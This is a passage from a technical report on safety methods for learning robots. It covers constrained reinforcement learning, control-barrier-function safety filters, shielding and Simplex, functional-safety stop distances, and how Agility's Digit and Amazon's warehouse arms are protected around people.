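None of these algorithms avoided harm during learning, either. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that such methods have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Over the whole of training, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier still caused unsafe events at about a quarter of the rate of ordinary PPO. Such events matter little in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected developers to move training into the real world because people are so hard to simulate. Most developers of commercial robots have not made that move. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI pointed out that a factory arm could be made safe by putting a barrier around it or shutting it down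 when anyone came close.

Another objection was that constrained RL only moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good cost. Ray and colleagues replied that costs are easier to reuse. A cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. But a reusable cost covers only harms that somebody has thought of, so it would not have protected the cardboard boxes beside the bin robot's aisle.

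### What an average hides

The limit in constrained RL applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare but serious accidents. Suppose that policy A lightly scrapes a shelf in every episode, at a cost of 1. Policy B knocks someone down in one episode out of 100, at a cost of 100, and has no mishaps in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1, so both meet a limit of d = 1, and training will favor whichever earns more reward.

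Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to limiting the average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches some threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes. The table shows how the two policies compare.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the cost reaches 50 | 0% | 1% |
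| Chance of any cost at all | 100% | 1% |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

A chance constraint can reject either policy, depending on the threshold. If it allows a cost of 50 or more in at most 0.5% of episodes, B fails. If it allows a nonzero cost in at most 5% of episodes, A fails because it scrapes shelves too often, and B passes. A chance constraint also ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold, so raising the cost of B's accident to 10,000 would not change the result. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity, but the designer must decide how many scraped shelves are as bad as one injured person.

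Both measures take far more data to estimate than an average does. In 1,000 episodes, policy B has about ten accidents, and the estimate for its worst 1% uses only those ten. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than one episode in a million, a developer would need about three million accident-free episodes. A simulator can run that many, but it may model accidents inaccurately.

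Rare events also give the policy little to learn from. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that imposing a chance constraint directly tended to stall training. They went back to limiting an average, the expected number of unsafe time steps per episode, and set the limit very low. The chance of any unsafe step in an episode cannot be higher than that average, so keeping the average at or below 0.01 limits the chance of a violation to 1%.

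This makes the robot more cautious than the designer asked for. If a typical violation lasts 50 steps, the robot is allowed one in only 0.02% of episodes rather than 1%. The guarantee also holds only if every step counts equally, but Mestres and colleagues got better results by giving later steps less weight. With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula shows that a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only that the chance of a violation is below about 30%.

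### Constraints on real walking and flying robots

Constrained RL reached real legged robots within a few years of Safety Gym, but mainly to save engineers' time. A reward for walking often has ten or more terms, such as speed, smoothness and energy use, and tuning their weights can take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints, such as limits on the angle and speed of each joint. Unlike penalty weights, these limits have a physical meaning, and engineers can read many of them from the robot's specifications.

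Kim and colleagues enforced the limits with a barrier, a term in the training objective that drops steeply as a cost approaches its limit. Early policies break many limits, so the software starts with thresholds the current policy can meet and guides it towards the real ones. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, changing only one reward weight between them. The robots walked over difficult ground in real-world tests. Kim and colleagues did the training in simulation, where they say safe exploration is unimportant.

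*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", describes an even simpler method. When the simulated robot breaks a limit, the software ends the episode with some probability, and the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. If it could still expect 100 points, a 5% chance of termination lowers that by 5 points on average. The penalty therefore grows with the reward the robot still stands to earn. The method works with standard algorithms such as PPO with minor code changes. Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, learned to cross challenging terrain this way, under constraints on walking style as well as safety.

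Mestres and colleagues at Caltech extended such trials to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. At each update, their algorithm follows the direction that would most improve the reward, altered only as much as needed to keep the cost under its limit or bring it back down. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture. For instance, its base had to stay at least 40 cm above the ground while it squatted. The drone learned to fly between targets while obstacles moved towards it.

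In simulation, both robots broke their limits much less often than with ordinary PPO. The policies then worked on the physical machines without further training, and the drone dodged two approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues proved that violations stay small throughout training, with high probability, but they acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the proof's assumptions.

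All these results come from real-robot trials of policies trained in simulation. The limits mostly protected the robot's joints, balance and posture, and only the drone had to avoid moving objects. None of the trials measured harm to people.

### Vision-language-action models trained with a cost

Constraints on joints and posture are easy to calculate from a robot's sensors, but a VLA that works from camera images first has to recognise what it might hit. SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model with RL under a limit on harm. *SafeDojo* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, does the trial and error inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see if the robot made a given movement.

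One network judges from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. A Lagrange multiplier holds the average of an attempt's 16 highest contact probabilities to a limit of 0.2. The networks learned about collisions from simulated recordings, half of which contained a collision, so no real robot had to hit anything during training.

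The researchers then tested the policies on real Franka robot arms, with a box standing in the way. There were five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with ten attempts at each:

| Method | Completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 (76%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 (40%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| WoVR, a video-model method with no safety cost | 33 of 50 (66%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |

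WoVR's arm touched the box in two-thirds of the attempts it completed. SafeDojo and SafeVLA, both trained with a cost, did so in 10% or less of theirs, so SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA came mostly from completing the tasks more often. The samples are small, so SafeDojo's true rate of safe success could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The cost also counts a light brush as much as a hard blow.

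The multiplier still needed tuning. On one simulated task, safe success was 48% with the self-adjusting multiplier and 46% with a fixed one. The starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6, partly because training had too few updates for λ to correct a poor start. The final policy's predicted cost on that task was about half the limit, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this does not show that the robot would meet a limit on actual collisions.

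### A lift vehicle and a warehouse project

Researchers have also tried constrained RL on industrial vehicles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift* (Brescia, Maci and colleagues, 2023) compares eight algorithms in a Safety Gym simulation of a machine that weighs several hundred kilograms and raises a worker in a basket. The simulated vehicle trained with three hazards around it and then had to drive down a hallway with twenty.

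The reward already included fixed penalties for shaking the basket and driving through a hazard, so training the ordinary RL algorithms also tested weighted penalties, at least with those weights. These algorithms learned to reach the goal but did not keep clear of the hazards. By the end of training, CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept clear of them on average. CPO had the best results overall, though it had done poorly in Safety Gym's own tasks, so the ranking of these algorithms seems to depend heavily on the task.

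No algorithm always stayed within the limits, either in training or in the hallway. When CPO failed, the vehicle was moving slowly, but another constrained method drove through hazards hundreds of times at about 3 metres per second. Brescia and colleagues, whose own evidence comes only from simulation, concluded that success in simple benchmarks had hidden the problems that keep such methods out of industry.

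*Robots Can Learn To Safely Navigate Warehouses*, a 2022 article from Carnegie Mellon University, describes several learning methods for warehouse robots that share the floor with workers. One was a form of constrained RL that first learns a model of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. In Safety Gym, it broke the limits far less often than earlier methods and needed much less practice. The team's test robot did well in path-planning experiments at the university's manufacturing centre, but the article does not link those experiments to the constrained method. The team planned to continue working towards deployment, but the article names no warehouse that had adopted the technology.

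The highest grade any of these studies supports is therefore a real-robot trial. None documents a commercial robot trained with constrained RL, although a company could be using it without saying so publicly.

### Why engineers often settle for weighted penalties

When Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid to squat, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty was about as safe and capable as their constrained method. The right penalty weight varied greatly between tasks and they saw no way to know it beforehand, but an engineer with a fast simulator can try several weights and keep the best policy.

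Constrained methods also have settings to tune, so an engineer who switches to one may only be trading one kind of tuning for another. Kim and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and often train unstably, which fits SafeDojo's results.

A constraint also does little to reduce the need for other protection. It lowers the average harm in training but cannot block a particular dangerous movement once the robot is at work. Blocking one requires a separate check on each action or a stop system. An engineer who has to install that protection anyway has less reason to switch to a constraint when a penalty already produces a good policy.

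The case for constraints is stronger when a robot has many limits, or when engineers want to reuse the same training set-up on different machines, as Kim and colleagues did. They can also help where no penalty seems to work. With the drone, ordinary PPO gained reward at the expense of safety, and raising its penalties made training unstable. The constrained method kept violations low with little tuning, though Mestres and colleagues concede that PPO might have done as well with more careful penalty tuning.

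## Safety filters: checking each action before the robot takes it

A safety filter checks each action while the robot is at work, whereas constrained RL limits only average harm. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a filter into three parts. A monitor scores how close the robot is to breaking a limit, a fallback policy supplies safe actions, and an intervention rule determines when and how to use them. The filter can work with any policy, whether learned through RL or from demonstrations.

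Engineers build and assess a safety function, such as a scanner-triggered stop, to a stated reliability. Most safety filters, however, are ordinary software reading ordinary sensors, and their failure rates haven't been assessed. Even if a filter's mathematics is correct, the computer running it can freeze. Clearpath Robotics, which makes wheeled robots, does not guarantee any level of safety or reliability for its software or for hardware that isn't safety-rated.

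### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures the safety margin in the current state x. It is positive when the robot is inside its limit and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where the positive constant α sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may shrink. A robot that starts with margin h₀ therefore still has at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which is always above zero.

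Suppose that the bin robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people. Then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. If α is 2 per second and the robot drives straight towards someone standing still, its speed can be at most 2(d − 0.5):

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
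| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the policy's choice, u_policy, breaks the condition, the filter picks the allowed action nearest to it:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For example, when the robot is 0.6 m from the person, the policy might propose moving towards them at 0.8 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, whereas an emergency stop would have halted the robot.

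The example assumes the robot can change speed as required. Slowing down along this curve from 1.0 m/s means braking at 2 m/s², which might topple a tall load. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s when they are 0.6 m apart. If a rack behind the robot blocks its way, no allowed action is left.

### When the filter has the wrong distance

The guarantee covers only the margin the software calculates. Suppose a person is 0.6 m away but the camera misses them, and the nearest person it detects is 3 m away. The software calculates a margin of 2.5 m and allows up to 5 m/s. The robot can satisfy the condition at every step and still hit the undetected person.

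Designers can widen the margin to allow for measurement error, but van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, warns that uncertain estimates can make these filters too conservative. A wider margin also does not protect a person whom no sensor has detected.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured the effect of such errors. The filter protected a designated object from a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. In one simulated test, the object moved up to 30 cm during the task:

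| What the filter used | Episodes in which the object was disturbed |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| The object's estimated position at the start | 30.3% |
| Camera tracking | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and position throughout | 18.4% |

Many collisions remained even when the filter had exact information. The filter only approximated how the arm would move, and it did not cover the elbow or upper arm. In 6 of the 624 episodes with camera tracking, the model that identifies the hazard got it wrong, so the filter guarded the wrong object. Whenever the filter found no allowed action, the software carried out the policy's original one.

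*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also compares filters that receive exact positions with filters that work from images. The image-based filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high in a grasping task and a wiping task.

A warehouse robot's perception can fail in many ways, even when no component breaks. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a talk by Amazon Robotics' head of robotics safety, lists several hypothetical examples from a hazard analysis. A passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds as someone steps into the gap. Workers wear yellow vests that the training data did not cover. The lighting changes, and the vision system's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. A check for faulty parts would miss most of these problems.

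### Shielding and Simplex

Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance, while shielding suits rules about distinct situations, such as "never share an aisle with a forklift". Before the robot starts work, software uses the rule and a simplified model of what can happen next to work backwards from the forbidden situations. It marks every action after which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding them. For example, entering an empty dead-end aisle breaks no rule, but a forklift could follow the robot in and trap it, so the shield blocks that action and another replaces it.

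Checking an action is quick once the preparation is done, but the preparation can take an enormous amount of computation. Ten robots on a floor of 1,000 squares can be arranged in about 10³⁰ ways, so designers have to simplify the model. The safety guarantee also fails if something happens that the model left out, such as a worker opening a door into the aisle.

Simplex is an older design, which Cao and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper by their co-author Lui Sha. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A switch transfers control to the backup while the backup can still bring the system to safety. The four-legged robot that practised with a fallback controller used a similar design. So did Recovery RL, but its recovery policy was learned and had no proof that it would work.

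### From a cake to a kicked robot

Researchers have used filters on learning robots for nearly a decade. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) added a step to a neural network to replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The step enforced 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits on a UR5 industrial arm. The collision limits work much like a barrier function, lowering the arm's maximum approach speed as it nears an obstacle.

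A policy trained in simulation without the filter reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over, while one trained and run with the filter avoided the balloon. The real arm then learned from scratch to reach past a cake, and never touched it in six hours of training. This was safe exploration on a physical robot, although the cake and the target stayed still, and a camera located obstacles by printed barcodes rather than by recognising them.

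The filter also sped up learning in simulation. The best version reached a set level of reward in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 without a filter. It learned from both the corrected actions and the original proposals, with a penalty for unsafe proposals. A version trained only on the corrected actions never learned the task. Recovery RL similarly needed to learn from the actions its policy proposed.

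A team from Darmstadt and Huawei tried to give the policy only safe actions to choose from. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) explains their method, ATACOM, with the example of a point that stays on a sphere by moving only along its surface. ATACOM treats the robot's limits as a similar surface, called the constraint manifold, and lets the policy choose only directions along it. Because a computer sends commands at intervals, the robot drifts slightly off the surface. A correction pulls it back, but small violations remain. The method also accounts only for the current step, so moving obstacles could still gradually trap the robot.

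The 2021 results came from simulated air hockey. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), tested the method on a real KUKA arm, which refined its air-hockey policy by practicing on a table. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a newer variant on three tasks in simulation.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applied the Simplex idea to a real four-legged robot. A learning controller, called the student, controls the robot until it reaches the edge of a zone set well inside the safety limits. A second controller, called the teacher, then brings the robot back using actions calculated from a physics model. The student also learns from the teacher's rescues, and trains on more of them when the robot is close to its limits.

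The student had already trained in simulation. After 20 runs of 15 seconds on the real robot, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off. With both student and teacher active, the robot withstood kicks, sideways pushes and weights of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. These demonstrations did not establish a failure rate. The teacher's guarantee assumes a limit on how much reality differs from the physics model.

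On a simulated obstacle course, the teacher alone finished in 55.5 seconds without a fall or collision. The full system, with teacher and student together, took 45.3 seconds. Learning made the robot faster on this course, but it wasn't needed to prevent falls or collisions.

### What companies use

The most common filters in industry are much simpler. The controller of an industrial arm typically caps joint angles, speeds and forces, and planning software checks a path against a map of known obstacles before the robot moves. Google's waste-sorting robots had both. Pham and colleagues generated their joint limits automatically from robot description files, which manufacturers often publish.

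Barrier functions are also available commercially. IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine (2022) reported a validation in an industrial set-up for robots that work beside people, and MathWorks' *Enforce Barrier Certificate Constraints for Collision-Free Robots* shows how to use a ready-made barrier-function block in the company's engineering software. The clearest example of a finished product is Supervisor, from the Caltech spin-off 3Laws, whose safety layer uses control barrier functions, according to a joint announcement by Open Navigation and 3Laws. Robotics 24/7's *MODEX 2026* says Supervisor sits between a mobile robot's navigation software and its motor controllers and adjusts dangerous commands, which avoids unnecessary stops. The trade-show listing gives an efficiency gain of more than 20%, but this is a sales figure. No public document shows how many working robots run Supervisor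 or how many collisions it has prevented.

The documentation for Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, recommends using Supervisor alongside safety-rated systems rather than as a replacement for them. The filter can slow or steer the robot early enough that the safety-rated stop rarely has to act.

Negri proposes something similar for warehouse robots. The robot he analyzes can only run normally or make an emergency stop. He would add a supervisor that can also slow it, to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The supervisor would also slow the robot when its sensors degrade or the scene looks unlike its training data, which would address some failures that a barrier function misses. In March 2026 the design was still in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a ten-robot pilot.

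### Whether filters make robots timid

A common objection is that a filtered robot avoids harm by getting less done. Agarwal's tests with stationary objects seem to support this at first, because the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the object but failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The full breakdown, which follows from the published rates, looks better:

| Result | No filter | With filter |
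|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Completed with a collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Failed without a collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Failed with a collision | 38.5% | 16.4% |

The robot failed about as often without the filter (40.0% of episodes) as with it (38.4%), but most of the failures without the filter also involved a collision. A collision here means the object moved more than a millimetre, so some were trivial.

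With moving objects, average task success went from 62.9% to 61.4%. That difference could be due to chance, but the test could not rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. On a small real robot arm, the filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the filter caused the two extra failures.

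Stricter filters can interfere more with the robot's work. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that guards the whole arm and anything it is holding. In simulation, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because some collisions had previously ended the task. But successful attempts took about 9% more steps, and in one group of tasks, where the target object varied, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%.

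With an existing filter that guarded only the gripper, the robot completed more tasks (68.1%) than with the stricter filter, but had three times as many collisions. The two filters were about equal on tasks completed without a collision, at 54.4% for the gripper-only filter and 52.1% for the stricter one. Most of the gap in completed tasks therefore came from tasks that the robot completed with a collision under the gripper-only filter.

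Some of the remaining failures happened because the policy did not take the filter into account. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the arm keep reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch, when it needed a different plan. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) reports a way to reduce this problem by applying the filter during training, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter at run time. However, removing the filter also removes the check on each action that it was there to provide.

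## Safety-rated stops and separation in warehouses and factories

Fences, laser scanners and emergency stops protected factory workers from robots long before robots could learn, and they still provide most of the protection around learning robots in industry. Engineers design them according to functional safety, the discipline of making sure protective actions work when needed. Unlike most safety filters, these safety functions must meet a stated limit on their failure rate.

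### From hazards to performance levels

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They go through everything people will do with or near the robot, including cleaning, repairs and foreseeable misuse, and list the ways it could hurt them. The bin robot could drive into a worker, trap a hand against the rack or drop a bin on a foot. A design change may remove some of these hazards. For each remaining hazard, the engineers choose a safety function and decide how reliable it must be.

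Many machine builders use the standard ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliable a safety function must be. The required performance level depends on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are near the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. A robot that could break someone's leg in a busy aisle, but moves slowly enough to dodge, needs a safety function at performance level d (PLd). If people couldn't dodge it, the function would need level e.

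| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the safety function from working, such as a relay stuck in the "on" position. It can injure someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone notices the fault. A fleet of 500 robots that each work 20 hours a day runs for a total of 3.65 million hours a year. At level d, its owner should expect between 0.4 and 3.7 dangerous failures a year for each safety function. To get the rate that low, engineers usually install two channels that check each other, so that one broken relay stops the robot instead of disabling the stop.

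The safety function runs on an independent safety controller with its own sensors and its own means of cutting power to the motors, so the policy cannot override it. Engineers can therefore assume that the policy might command the worst possible movement at the worst possible moment, and check that the safety controller would still prevent an injury.

For a company, a safety-rated stop has a big advantage over constrained RL. Engineers can retrain the policy every week without reassessing the stop, and they do not need to show what the policy has learned about people. This probably explains much of the gap between research on safe learning and what industry uses.

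The arrangement works only if the policy can't change the numbers in the safety calculation. If the stopping distance assumes a speed of 1.0 m/s, the safety controller must measure the speed itself and stop the robot when it goes faster. The policy may also lengthen the braking distance by picking up an unusually heavy bin. A stop protects people only from the robot's movement, and the bin robot could repeatedly crush boxes beside its aisle without triggering one.

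### How far away the robot must stop

A robot without a fence needs enough distance to stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for this distance. In a slightly simplified form, it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C is a margin for errors in the measured positions and for how far someone can reach into the zone before a sensor responds.

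Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers normally assume if no sensor measures it, and the robot drives at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s, then takes another 0.4 s to stop, travelling 0.2 m as it brakes. The margin is 0.3 m. The second column shows the same robot with a detector that is 0.2 s slower.

| Part of the distance | Reacts in 0.1 s | Reacts in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 1.12 m |
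| Robot drives on before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Margin | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.40 m | 1.92 m |

Every extra tenth of a second that a detector takes to respond adds 26 cm to the required separation between robot and worker. With a worker 1.5 m away, a robot with a fast detector could keep moving, while one with a slow detector would have to stop. A warehouse with slow detectors therefore needs more floor space or loses output.

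More than half of the distance in either case comes from the person's walking, which the designer cannot control. The barrier function in the earlier filter example let the robot approach at 1.0 m/s from only 1.0 m away because it was calculated for a person standing still. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s helps less than one might expect, since the first robot would still need 0.88 m with the same braking force.

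### Why cutting the power does not make a walking robot safe

A category 0 stop cuts power to a machine's motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). Either can be safe for a fixed arm, whose brakes lock the joints when the power is cut. A wheeled cart with brakes also comes to rest when it loses power.

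A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls if they lose power. The newest version of Agility's Digit weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and is nearly six feet (1.8 m) tall (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). If its centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases around 1,100 joules. The falling robot could also hit someone standing more than 1.4 m away, outside the separation distance in the first example.

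The robot therefore has to stay powered until it reaches a posture it can hold without motors, such as sitting, and a person may keep walking towards it in the meantime. If the stop took 1.5 s instead of 0.4 s, and the robot slowed steadily from 1.0 m/s over 0.75 m, the formula would give 3.71 m before any allowance for a fall.

It also weakens the argument for treating the policy as untrusted. Some software has to balance the robot during the stop, and Digit's normal balance controller was trained in simulation. If that controller also runs during a safety stop, the safety function includes a learned component, however the robot detects people. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's account of its safety work, describes the controlled stop but doesn't identify the software that keeps the robot upright.

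### How Digit's protection developed

Agility started as a small research team whose robots operated well away from the public, and it admits that safety was then far from a priority. Up to the third generation of Digit, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop, which depended on a person watching and pressing it in time.

The company then added an external safety controller, and the robot fell over when its link to the controller failed. Stopping when a safety signal disappears is standard good practice for a conventional industrial arm, but it created a new hazard on Digit.

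In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced the next version of Digit, with an onboard safety controller, a category 1 stop and a stop button on the robot. Automation World reports that the controller's safety functions meet PLd and that its components communicate over a protocol designed for safety signals. The controller can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. If communication with the robot fails, Digit can come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Agility also gave customers' staff a handheld control so they could intervene on site.

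Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people working around Digit, so it put every robot it deployed behind physical barriers. The barriers are about waist high, according to an Agility interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. This report counts fenced Digits as in commercial use, with the fence keeping people away from them. A PLd controller makes the stop more reliable, but it cannot stop the robot for a person its sensors don't detect.

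But fences limit how many robots a warehouse can hold. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures alone would cover about 2,800 square metres.

Agility's approach is "cooperative safety", a term that Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, explained to Tech Briefs (2025). A cooperatively safe robot can be in the same area as people but does not touch the same objects at the same time. Collaborative safety is more demanding because a person and a robot may handle the same part together. In May 2025, Wise said that no humanoid was even cooperatively safe.

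She also explained why the safety methods of wheeled warehouse robots do not transfer easily to humanoids. Wheeled robots keep their distance from people and stop when anyone comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to do its job, so it can't avoid everything its sensors detect and must be able to tell a person from a rack.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people without a fence. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how it responds to a person by moving out of the way, standing still or lowering itself to a seated position. An onboard NVIDIA computer detects people using the robot's cameras and other vision-based sensors. Lights and sounds warn people before the robot moves, and an independent safety controller supports the system.

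Agility also plans to add protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports a partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for machines. FORT will supply a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot instantly, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. The pendant builds on the remote stop that Digit started with and is now one of several layers of protection.

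Humanoid robots do not yet work without fences in commercial use. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* dated the first customer units to December 2026, but at the September launch Agility put early access in mid-2027 and wider availability in late 2027. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, is on a similar schedule. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials from 2027 at the logistics company GXO will have to validate Apollo's safety before any large rollout.

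### What learning does in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon separates its robots from people to different degrees. Its oldest type, the drive unit, carries shelves of goods across a fenced storage area that people normally stay out of. Staff who have to go in wear a vest that lets the robots detect them and keep away. Proteus, which Amazon introduced in 2022, moves wheeled carts through areas where people work, so it has to detect people and stop.

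The company's arms stay in one place, which makes them easier to separate from people, and they use more learning. One of them, Robin, picks parcels out of a pile. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet handled up to 6 million parcels a day and had moved more than 2 billion. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes how Robin chooses its picks. A model trained on past picks ranks the possible picks by their estimated chance of success, and a separate check then tests the best ones for collisions and can reject them.

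Vulcan, an arm that puts goods on shelves, is the better documented case. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology behind it, which had completed more than 500,000 stows in a large warehouse. The arm puts each item into a fabric bin behind elastic bands, often after pushing other items aside. Learned vision models estimate the space behind the bands, hand-written routines carry out the movement, and force sensors detect whether the item is going in. If it isn't, the arm pulls the item back and sends it round for another attempt.

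The system also has a learned "risk model", but "risk" here means the chance that a stow will fail. The model predicts the chance of success and the time needed for each combination of item, bin and routine, so that the planner can store more items per hour. In a test, it raised that rate by about 7% over a simpler method that ranked routines by past success.

To train this model, Amazon let the robot learn by trial and error in a working warehouse, which most makers of commercial robots avoid. In up to 5% of attempts, the software relaxed its usual margins or picked a routine at random, to collect data on results outside its normal choices. Amazon could accept the risk because a bad choice usually meant a dropped toy or a bent book, and because the robot worked at a fixed station, chose among a small set of routines, and had force sensors that could interrupt them.

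Human observers labelled the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |

The robot stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At these rates it would drop about ten items an hour and damage one roughly every hour and a half. That was tolerable for a product under development, although Hudson and colleagues wanted fewer failures. A safety function rated PLd may have no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. A learned system can therefore be reliable enough to stock shelves but still hundreds of thousands of times too unreliable to protect a person.

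The paper discusses protective stops mainly as a constraint on motion planning. The arm hangs from a moving frame, and if the two accelerate together carelessly, the forces can trigger a protective stop, so engineers plan their combined movement to avoid this. The robot may also make the work safer for people. If it filled only the top rows, staff would not need step ladders, and Hudson and colleagues estimate that staff would stow 4.5% faster.

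### Learned person detection as a safety function

All these arms use learning to control how they do the job. Digit 5 also relies on learned detection to determine when to stop for a person. A safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, without identifying the object. A learned detector can tell a worker from a shelf, which lets a humanoid approach the shelf. But engineers then have to trust the detector, even if they still treat the policy as untrusted.

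NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in 2026 to support such systems. It consists of a computer, IGX Thor, and safety software that runs on it. The computer contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically separate from the processors that run the AI models. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3. This grade comes from another standard, IEC 61508, and covers the same failure rates as performance level e. Agility is building its detection system on IGX Thor and part of the Halos software.

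NVIDIA has published the design of a related system in more detail. It uses cameras fixed to the building to protect people around forklifts and other robots:

1. A learned vision system detects and tracks people and vehicles. It turns their positions into events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor watches for conditions that could make the vision system unreliable, including a blocked camera, a lost connection or images unlike its training data. If the lights dim, for example, it raises an alert.
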